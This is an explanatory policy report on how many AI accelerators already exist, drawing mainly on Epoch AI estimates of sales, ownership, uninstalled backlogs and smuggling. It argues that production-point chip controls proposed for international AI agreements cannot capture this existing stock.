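# Existing stocks of AI accelerators and the limits of controls on chip production

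## What controls on chip production count and what they leave out

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built mainly for training and running AI models. Developers of the most capable models need tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would restrain AI development by controlling its hardware. Governments would count new chips as they leave the factory, cap their number, or withhold them from anyone who refuses inspection. These are production-point controls, because they apply where companies make chips or their parts.

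Controls on chip production cover only chips made after the controls take effect. They leave out the existing stock, meaning every working accelerator made before then, whether in data centers, warehouses or private hands. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. How much this gap weakens an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose, how fast production grows and how fast old chips drop out of use.

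### From design to data center

Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) make up about half of all accelerators sold. Other designs include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend.

Most of these companies have others manufacture their chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that design takes a year or longer and ends in a set of files describing the chip's physical layout. The files go to a fabrication plant, usually one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds up the circuits in layers on silicon wafers 30 centimeters across, in a process with hundreds of steps. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The wafer is then ready to be cut into rectangular dies. The die that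 does the arithmetic is called the logic die.

A logic die also needs memory that can supply it with data quickly enough. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. TSMC places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a technique called CoWoS. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). After testing, manufacturers mount the package on a circuit board, build the boards into servers, and ship the servers to a data center.

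Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes an AI chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before it ships. More time may pass between delivery and installation.

Where chips are counted also matters. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. The same logic lines also make processors for phones, PCs and networking gear, so an inspector would see mostly chips unrelated to AI there and almost only AI chips at the packaging stage.

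### Why treaty designers start at the factory

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) suggested an early version of the idea, an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. They argued that the concentrated supply chain could make these records precise, and that it would be hard to build a plant for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways of checking compliance, including inspections of fabrication plants to establish how many chips each one makes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred following chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly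 because a covert data center may be hard to detect.

Because only a handful of fabrication plants, packaging facilities and memory producers exist, governments could also stop production altogether if more targeted measures all failed, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. Huawei's Ascend chips are the one sizable exception to the TSMC bottleneck. They are made through a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and they were roughly 6 percent of the 2025 total by Epoch AI's count. Controlling their production would require China's cooperation, even if controls in Taiwan worked perfectly.

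Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley turned the idea into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft has the United States and China leading a coalition to prevent the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under Article VI, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring of every new AI chip, from the fabrication of memory and logic through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer to installation in a declared cluster. Countries would have to declare any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A plant where monitoring was not feasible, or had not yet begun, would have to stop making AI chips until the Technical Body was satisfied.

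Article VI would also ordinarily allow chip sales among members and block sales to outsiders. Transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which includes the United States and China. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule for equipment on the grounds that a chip typically lasts only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. The Executive Council could also limit total annual chip output. The limit should leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a country from stockpiling hardware and then leaving the agreement.

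Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants. They concede that chips are harder to inspect because it is hard to tell what a chip does from its outside, although current accelerators stand out for their large HBM capacity and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices.

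Article VI has no provision for chips already running when the agreement begins. The draft covers those in Article V, which would require each country to register its existing clusters and move them into monitored facilities.

### Stock, flow and the unit of count

Production is a flow, measured in chips per year. The chips in working order on a given date are a stock. One line of arithmetic connects them:

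stock at year's end = stock at year's start + chips made − chips retired

Monitors at the factory gate measure the chips made and neither of the other two quantities.

A hypothetical country makes 100 identical accelerators in year one, 200 in year two and 400 in year three, and none breaks down. A production-point control starts on the first day of year three and works perfectly. At the end of that year, the inspectors have 400 serial numbers and the country has 700 chips. The control has therefore registered 57 percent of working capacity, a fraction called the coverage share. The inspectors could not calculate this share from their own records, which would be the same whether the country had entered year three with 3,000 chips or none. If the agreement had halted production instead, the register would be empty and 300 chips would still be running.

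Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* approximates the stock by adding up estimated shipments, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and in later years for other companies. It does not subtract retired chips. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals extend about 1.5-fold to either side of the central estimate. The totals are precise enough to give the rough size of the stock, but an inspector could not use them to locate the chips.

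A simple count of chips doesn't measure their total computing capacity, because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. Researchers therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The unit has more than one definition. Accelerators can work with numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a "total processing performance" of 15,824, which is the speed in trillions multiplied by the bit length (989 × 16). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of the H100.

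The choice of number format makes little difference for most chips, because shorter numbers speed them up by about the same factor as the H100. It does matter for chips that gain no speed from shorter numbers. A chip that performed 989 trillion operations per second in either format would count as one H100-equivalent by MIRI's 16-bit measure but about half of one by Epoch AI's. Figures from the two sources can be compared only when the format is known.

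Operations per second are also an incomplete measure of what hardware can do. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's page of its latest findings, reports that capacity for "agentic inference" (running models that carry out tasks as agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agentic inference figure is based on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. H100-equivalents probably overstate how well older chips do that kind of work.

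### What the gap does to different goals

Governments might want to know how much AI computing power exists, limit the total, or stop any single actor from gathering enough for a forbidden project, such as training a model above an agreed size. The uncounted older chips interfere with each goal in a different way.

Uncertainty about the number of older chips matters least when the goal is to estimate the total. Suppose the inspectors in the invented country guess the number of older chips and could be wrong by up to 150. Later production does not add to that error because they count every new chip, so once the fleet reaches 3,000 chips, the error is at most 5 percent. Retirements make the total somewhat less certain, since nobody records when an unregistered chip is retired.

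A cap on new output cannot bring the total below the number of older chips still available. Whether the cap is 50 a year or zero, the 300 older chips remain available until they fail or their owners switch them off. A cap set at replacement level, which Article VI allows, also requires an estimate of how many old chips retire each year, and factory records do not contain one.

The size of the whole fleet hardly matters if the aim is to stop one actor. If a forbidden project takes 100 chips, anyone who already has 100 can begin. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. They calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take two years to reach that limit. At the same rate, 1,600 H100s would take about a week. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock at more than 15 million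 H100-equivalents (8-bit), so 1,600 is roughly 0.01 percent of it. A register covering 99.9 percent of that stock would still miss about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

A set of 1,600 missing chips would amount to a violation only if someone brought them under common control and connected them well enough to train a model. The tolerable number of missing chips also depends heavily on the ban's compute threshold. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit only runs above 10^27 operations, and on the same assumptions a run of that size would occupy about 32,000 H100s for a year.

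### A passing problem or a lasting one

People who think the gap is minor can point to how fast production is growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. At this rate, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock, even if chips last forever. Chips made before an agreement would soon be a small share of the total. They would also become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, although such chips remain widely used for other work.

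In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building tamper-resistant enforcement devices into new chips. They think a census of older chips could reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of them in a limited number of large data centers and already keep records for export control. Perfect coverage would be very difficult, they acknowledge, but they expect the uncounted chips to be comparable to marginal sources of computing power such as consumer chips. They also argue that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead of those with less and can use the lead to build defenses. On that view, an agreement has to govern the frontier of computing power as it advances, and can still work if a modest number of older chips go uncounted.

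Scher and colleagues reject the growth argument. They think the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their proportion of the total. An old chip keeps its full capacity as its share shrinks, and it can be used immediately. They acknowledge that their draft agreement lets existing chips keep running, so a country that broke it could build a forbidden system quickly; if the world dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

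In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold, and adds that governments expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand or keep inspectors out of military data centers. Wasil and colleagues list using older chips as a way to evade monitoring of customs data. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden capacity the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

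The argument from growth also assumes that factories keep making chips. Existing chips become a smaller share of the total every quarter if an agreement only counts new ones, but if it halts production, they remain all of the world's AI computing power for as long as they work.

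## The size of the existing stock against a year's production

At the end of 2025, the stock of AI accelerators equaled about a year and a half of production at that year's pace, measured by computing capacity, or closer to two years measured by number of chips. Both ratios rest on estimates, mainly from Epoch AI, because chip companies do not consistently disclose how many accelerators they sell. Journalists and market analysts often repeat Epoch AI's numbers, so agreement among these sources is weak evidence that the numbers are correct.

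### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

The method varies with what each company reveals. For Nvidia and AMD, Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, start from revenue. They divide it among chip models, using the companies' comments to investors, and then apply an estimated average price:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price paid

AMD reports revenue for its data center division without separating AI accelerators from ordinary server processors. But it disclosed that accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that quarterly revenue from its MI300 series first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. The main model, the MI300X, cost customers an estimated $10,000 to $15,000. Dividing $1 billion by the midpoint, $12,500, gives 80,000 chips for the quarter. Epoch AI's sales table lists 80,701, with a 90 percent interval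 from about 63,000 to 103,000.

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said that custom accelerators bring in 65 to 70 percent of its AI chip revenue. Epoch AI estimates how much of the custom accelerator revenue came from Google. It then estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's margin to the production cost, and divides the revenue from Google by that price to get the number of TPUs sold.

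Amazon publishes less, so the researchers used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two Amazon campuses serving the AI developer Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged this to be roughly half of all Trainium2 chips and put the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The timing is even rougher, because Epoch AI's table spreads 500,000 Trainium2 chips evenly over the four quarters of 2024, although the chip became available only late that year.

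For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. The US Commerce Department put 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI adopted a total close to SemiAnalysis's because that estimate was far more detailed. It suspects that the Commerce Department's figure covers only chips made entirely within China.

Most of the entries have a 90 percent interval, which Epoch AI produces by simulation. Each run draws a value for every uncertain input, such as a price or a product's share of revenue, from its plausible range and calculates the number of chips. The interval contains 90 percent of the results from many runs, and its width varies by maker. For the third quarter of 2025, it runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips for Nvidia's B300 and from 8,000 to 36,000 for AMD's MI325X.

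These intervals reflect only the uncertainty that the researchers built into the model. If they chose the wrong range for a price, the true number could lie well outside the interval. Amazon's entries have no intervals, and a note in the table calls Huawei's "relatively unprincipled."

### What the series leaves out

The series covers only the five largest designers, which Epoch AI believes account for the large majority of capacity. It leaves out others, such as Intel and the Chinese company Cambricon. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the series only in 2024. Epoch AI considers their earlier sales minor because they made less than 10 percent of chips in early 2024, but its own table implies a larger share, about a quarter of the capacity sold in the first quarter of that year.

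The discrepancy hardly affects the total. If those three companies had also supplied a quarter of capacity in 2022 and 2023, the series would be missing about half a million H100-equivalents, less than 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI counts retired chips in the total because it expects accelerators to last several years and thinks sales have grown too fast for losses among older chips to matter much. Based on the sales table, if every chip sold before October 2023 had left service by September 2025, the stock would have been smaller by about 1.0 million H100-equivalents (6 percent), or 2.3 million chips (12 percent). Actual losses were probably lower, since many chips from 2023 are likely still running.

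### From 2.5 million to about 40 million

The figures in Epoch AI's table add up to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (8-bit) by the end of March 2024, 6.9 million by the end of that year, and 16.5 million by the end of September 2025. Epoch AI gave a total of more than 15 million when it released the data on January 8, 2026. Running that hardware takes over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

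By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had put cumulative sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which several million were probably still awaiting installation. Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the same date. He probably used a later version of the same series, since his figure for early 2024 matches the sum of Epoch AI's table. Subtracting the September totals from these figures leaves between 4 and 5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025.

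*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) finds that the capacity sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet booked any revenue from its next generation, Rubin, in the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2026.

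An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, with data going back to 2022 and so including the surge of 2023, was higher, at 3.3-fold a year with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI presented it as the growth of total computing capacity but had fitted the trend to quarterly sales.

Sales and the stock can grow at very different rates. If sales had stopped growing at the end of 2025 and stayed at 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the stock would still have risen from 20 million to 38 million during 2026. Without retirements, its growth depends on how large the year's sales are next to what was already there:

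growth factor of the stock = 1 + (year's sales ÷ stock at year's start)

At the start of 2025 the stock was small relative to sales at the time, because little had been added before 2024. The stock therefore tripled during 2025, although the capacity added that year was only 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. If sales grow by the same factor each year for several years, the stock's annual growth approaches that factor. On the recent trend, it should be falling from 3 toward 2.5. In November 2026 Jason Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, which fits this pattern.

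If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, they would have reached 5.7, 7.1 and 8.9 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the stock to about 42 million by the end of September. Multiplying the September 2025 total by Li's annual growth factor of 2.6 gives nearly the same answer, 43 million. Both estimates assume that past growth continued, and the true total could easily differ by several million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about as much as all five designers together sold in the last quarter of 2024.

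### The stock-to-production ratio

The stock of AI accelerators tripled during 2025, from about 6.7 million to about 20 million H100-equivalents, an increase of about 13.3 million. The stock at the end of the year was therefore equal to about a year and a half of production at 2025's average pace.

Production was faster by December than in January. At 4.5 million a quarter, factories would have needed just over 13 months to match the entire stock.

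The same calculation works for any rate of growth. If the stock grows by a factor G in a year, it stood at 1/G of its present size a year ago, and the year's production makes up the rest:

stock-to-production ratio = G ÷ (G − 1)

A stock that triples every year has a ratio of 1.5. One that doubles has a ratio of 2, and one that grows by a fifth has a ratio of 6. The ratio is low today because the stock is growing fast. It would rise if growth slowed, even if the chips themselves stayed the same. (The formula leaves out retirements, which matter more the slower the growth.)

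Extending the trend to September 2026 gives a stock of 42 million H100-equivalents, after about 26 million were added in the previous four quarters. The stock was then 1.6 times the production of those four quarters, and equaled about 14 months of output at the most recent quarterly rate.

The ratio of the existing stock to a year's production barely changed while the stock grew by about 25 million H100-equivalents in a year. The stable ratio is therefore misleading for a government deciding when to start counting chips at the factory. A control that began in October 2025 would have left 16.5 million H100-equivalents unregistered, and one that began a year later would have left about 42 million.

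Errors in Epoch AI's estimates affect the ratio less than the totals, because overstating every year's sales by the same percentage leaves the ratio unchanged. An error in 2025 that earlier years did not share would distort it. If the true additions in 2025 were two-thirds of the estimate, the ratio would be about 1.75, and if they were 1.5 times the estimate, it would be about 1.3.

### The ratio by number of chips

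Based on Epoch AI's table, the five designers had sold 19.3 million physical chips by the end of September 2025, including 10.2 million in the preceding four quarters. Total sales were therefore 1.9 times those of the last four quarters when counted in chips, compared with 1.4 times when measured by capacity. At the rate of the third quarter of 2025, the factories would have needed about 21 months to match the stock in chips but only 13 months to match it in capacity.

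Old chips make up a larger share of the stock by number than by computing capacity, because each one does less. Google sold about 2.4 million of its small TPU v5e chips, which made up 12 percent of all the chips but 3 percent of the capacity. Nvidia sold nearly as many B200s and B300s, which supplied 35 percent of the capacity.

Recent growth in capacity has come more from better chips than from additional ones. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of accelerators sold per quarter rose by 20 percent, while their combined capacity rose almost 2.9-fold. Google's TPUs continued the pattern into 2026. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates about the same number of TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, but those supplied only 0.8 million H100-equivalents.

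If total unit sales kept rising by 20 percent a year, the existing stock in September 2026 would have reached about 2.6 times a year's production by number of chips, and 1.6 times by capacity. The higher figure applies to an inspector who has to find and tag each old chip.

The unit matters just as much for a limit on new production. If an agreement had frozen output at the number of chips sold in the third quarter of 2024, the same number of chips would have supplied 2.4 times the capacity with the mix of models sold a year later.

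### The age of the fleet

Sorting Epoch AI's table by date of sale gives the age of the stock at the end of September 2025, assuming no retirements:

| Sold | Capacity (H100e, 8-bit) | Share of capacity | Chips | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 11.6 million | 70% | 10.2 million | 53% |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | 3.9 million | 24% | 6.8 million | 35% |
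| Before October 2023 | 1.0 million | 6% | 2.3 million | 12% |

About 94 percent of the capacity was under two years old. Any fleet that grows this fast will be young. If the stock grows by a factor of G each year, the capacity more than one year old is what existed a year ago, or 1/G of the present total, and the capacity more than two years old is 1/G². At 2.5-fold growth, those shares are 40 percent and 16 percent. Half the capacity is younger than the doubling time, about nine months at this rate.

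The actual fleet in September 2025 was younger than the formula predicts because growth in the preceding years was faster than 2.5-fold. It has probably aged a little since then. The 5.0 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2024 would make up about 12 percent of a stock of 42 million.

In September 2025, an inventory limited to the last two years of sales would have covered nearly all the capacity but missed 2.3 million older chips, together equivalent to about a million H100s. That is about 600 times the 1,600 H100s that could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about a week. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because many of the older chips are weak and most are presumably scattered among ordinary uses.

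The stock's young age also makes it less likely to disappear soon on its own. When most of the capacity is less than a year old, most of its service life remains.

### Who owns the chips and where they are

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google first, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. Epoch AI divided its sales estimates among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its research on large data centers. The ownership figures therefore contain the errors in the sales estimates, plus errors from dividing those estimates among buyers.

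The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, and it rents mostly from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million. Including the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half of the world's operating capacity. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, less advanced language models, and models for images, biology and other fields.

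Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI counts in this category the chips it infers were sold to companies based in China, wherever those companies installed them. The category excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A separate Epoch AI dataset tracks where the chips end up, using customs records and China's domestic production. The method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so most of the trade starts there. Since 2022, 72 percent of capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, reports that the US share of new capacity reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number but only about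 10 percent of the capacity, because it relies more on weaker chips.

An older dataset, built differently, supports the same conclusion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on 500 systems and found about 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Such lists depend on what outsiders can see. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound because little information is available about China's computing infrastructure.

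China's share is therefore between 5 and 15 percent, depending on whether the measure counts owners, shipments or known systems. The measures also cover different periods, so they need not agree. Still, each percentage point of the stock at the end of 2025 represented 200,000 H100-equivalents.

### What concentration does for a regulator

Complete records from the five large US companies would have covered 71 percent of the capacity that existed at the end of 2025. All five are under US jurisdiction, so the US government could in principle demand the records without a treaty. Tracking individual data centers has covered less. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* included 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity. That is a large share for outside researchers to find, but they were looking for the largest and most visible sites, and each further site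 is likely to add less.

Companies and institutions outside the big five are the harder problem, and their holdings have grown even as their share of the stock has shrunk. In early 2024, they owned 37 percent of 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.9 million. At the end of 2025, they owned 29 percent of 20 million, or 5.8 million, about six times as much. If the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters, as Scher and colleagues believe, the big five's rising share is little reassurance.

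Some of these owners are easy to find. xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Memphis data centers at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned a little over a million. Specialized cloud companies and many smaller buyers owned the remaining chips, roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, and a baseline inventory would need the most effort per chip to find these.

Owners' records could show that Microsoft or Oracle has a chip, and in which building, but the developer training a model on it may be renting it. A regulator trying to stop one actor from gathering enough computing capacity for a forbidden project would need the rental contracts as well.

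The same concentration would affect the United States and China differently. The United States would have to open far more of its capacity to inspection than China would, but a halt to production would preserve its lead of about seven to one in installed hardware for as long as the chips lasted. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to resist such a freeze. American negotiators would have reason to doubt any Chinese declaration, because outside estimates of China's stock are too imprecise to check it.

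## Chips and parts outside operating data centers

A count of every chip in every known, running data center would still miss a large part of the stock. By far the largest group it would miss is the millions of new chips not yet installed because they lack a building or a power connection. These are probably also the easiest to find, since a few big companies buy most of the world's accelerators. Smugglers have taken other chips into China, and operators have removed old ones and resold some of them. Huawei has also kept a store of parts from which it can assemble more chips.

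### Chips waiting for power

Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents (8-bit) at the end of 2025 is a count of sales. To estimate how many were running, Epoch AI assumed a fixed delay between sale and operation. With a one-quarter delay, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. With a two-quarter delay, the total was about 12 million. Under these assumptions, 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents, or 20 to 40 percent of everything sold, were not yet running.

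The evidence for the delay comes mainly from one company. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months after delivery to start earning money, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. If every buyer needed only four weeks, the backlog would have been about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. But Nvidia may book a sale when it ships chips to a server builder, well before a cloud company receives the machine. CoreWeave's experience is also a poor guide to delays at a company that has the racks but no electricity for them.

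Amazon's cloud division, AWS, put racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips in intermediate warehouses because some US sites could not power them. *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (TechSpot, 2026) describes internal emails in which AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of these racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion worth a month after that. AWS used to take ownership only once finished racks reached a data center. It now does so earlier, under a procedure called Early Rack Receipt, because scarce hardware might otherwise go to another buyer.

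One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing the racks. A spokesperson denied that the company as a whole lacked a plan and said storing racks near their destination was common practice (SecurityDog, 2026, *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*). The emails describe deliveries, but the backlog also depends on how fast AWS installs the racks. At about $40,000 a chip, $3 billion buys at most 75,000 GPUs, or roughly 190,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit).

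In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, the technology writer Ed Zitron (2026) gives a far larger figure of more than $200 billion worth of GPUs in warehouses. He believes that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by cloud companies that take years to install the chips. At $40,000 each, $200 billion would buy 5 million GPUs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million in 2026, so Zitron's figure amounts to about ten months of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's own scenarios imply three to six months, so the two accounts are closer than Zitron's language suggests.

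Zitron's evidence is strongest for Microsoft. A source familiar with the company's GPUs told him and The Guardian that Microsoft had about 2.2 million of them. Zitron estimates that they are worth around $50 billion and need just under 2 gigawatts of power. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data center capacity were centered on AI chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has spoken of chips "sitting in inventory" because the company could not plug them in.

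None of this measures the backlog directly. The number of stored chips is estimated by subtracting running chips from purchases, so any running chips missing from the count would be wrongly counted as stored. When Zitron first published the Microsoft figure, he could not determine whether OpenAI had a separate allocation outside his data. The Amazon emails would support only a small part of his total even if AWS had installed none of the racks they cover, because early receipts in August and September 2026 came to about $8 billion.

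Company accounts do not settle the question either, because paying early for racks and any large building program would both lower cash flow. Amazon's trailing free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 龙 in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*.

Construction delays are even weaker evidence that chips are sitting in warehouses. *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, a piece in Zitron's newsletter, argued that only a third of announced US data center capacity was being built. SemiAnalysis attributes similar claims, that half of the data centers due in 2026 are late, to forecasts that take announcements at face value. A data center that was announced but isn't being built leaves chips in a warehouse only if someone has already bought chips for it.

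Rental prices suggest that owners would use their stored chips if they could. In October 2026, an index of the hourly price of renting a B200 stood at $6.01, about 40 percent above its January low, and even old A100s earned good rents. Prices can be this high despite a large backlog, because stored chips add nothing to the rental supply. They indicate a shortage of powered chips, which may last. Amazon has had to house construction workers in West Texas because it could not find enough plumbers and electricians there, and it expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 as well.

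Running capacity would therefore keep growing after production stopped. If factories had stopped at the end of 2025, installing the chips already sold would have raised running capacity by 25 percent assuming the shorter delay and about 67 percent assuming the longer one. The backlog has probably grown along with sales. If the stock followed the trend that puts it at 42 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, the same delays would leave 9 to 16 million idle.

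A check at installation would catch these chips even though they left the factory before the control began. The MIRI draft would also cover them in storage, because it would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. A GB300 rack, with 72 GPUs, is about 11 times that limit in H100-equivalents.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit) into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), in violation of US export controls. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Sales totals already include these chips, because Nvidia sold them, but their present owners and locations are unknown.

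Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China have risen quickly. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. For 2024, CNAS estimated 140,000, with a 90 percent interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Scher and colleagues estimated that China had 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The overlap among the later estimates only modestly supports any of them, because ChinaTalk projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method.

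For the supply side of its estimate, Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and news investigations alleged were diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that sum. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI estimates at about 80,000 chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

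The researchers then scaled the sum up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. That rate was influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it affects the estimate more than any single case does. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and the same allegations yield an estimate eight times as high at 10 percent as at 80 percent. The researchers also discounted for false or overstated allegations, and their supply-side estimate had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

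On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of 700,000 for the two years, with an upper end of 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the supply side. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated.

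Other evidence supports the order of magnitude. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities sellers stated implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

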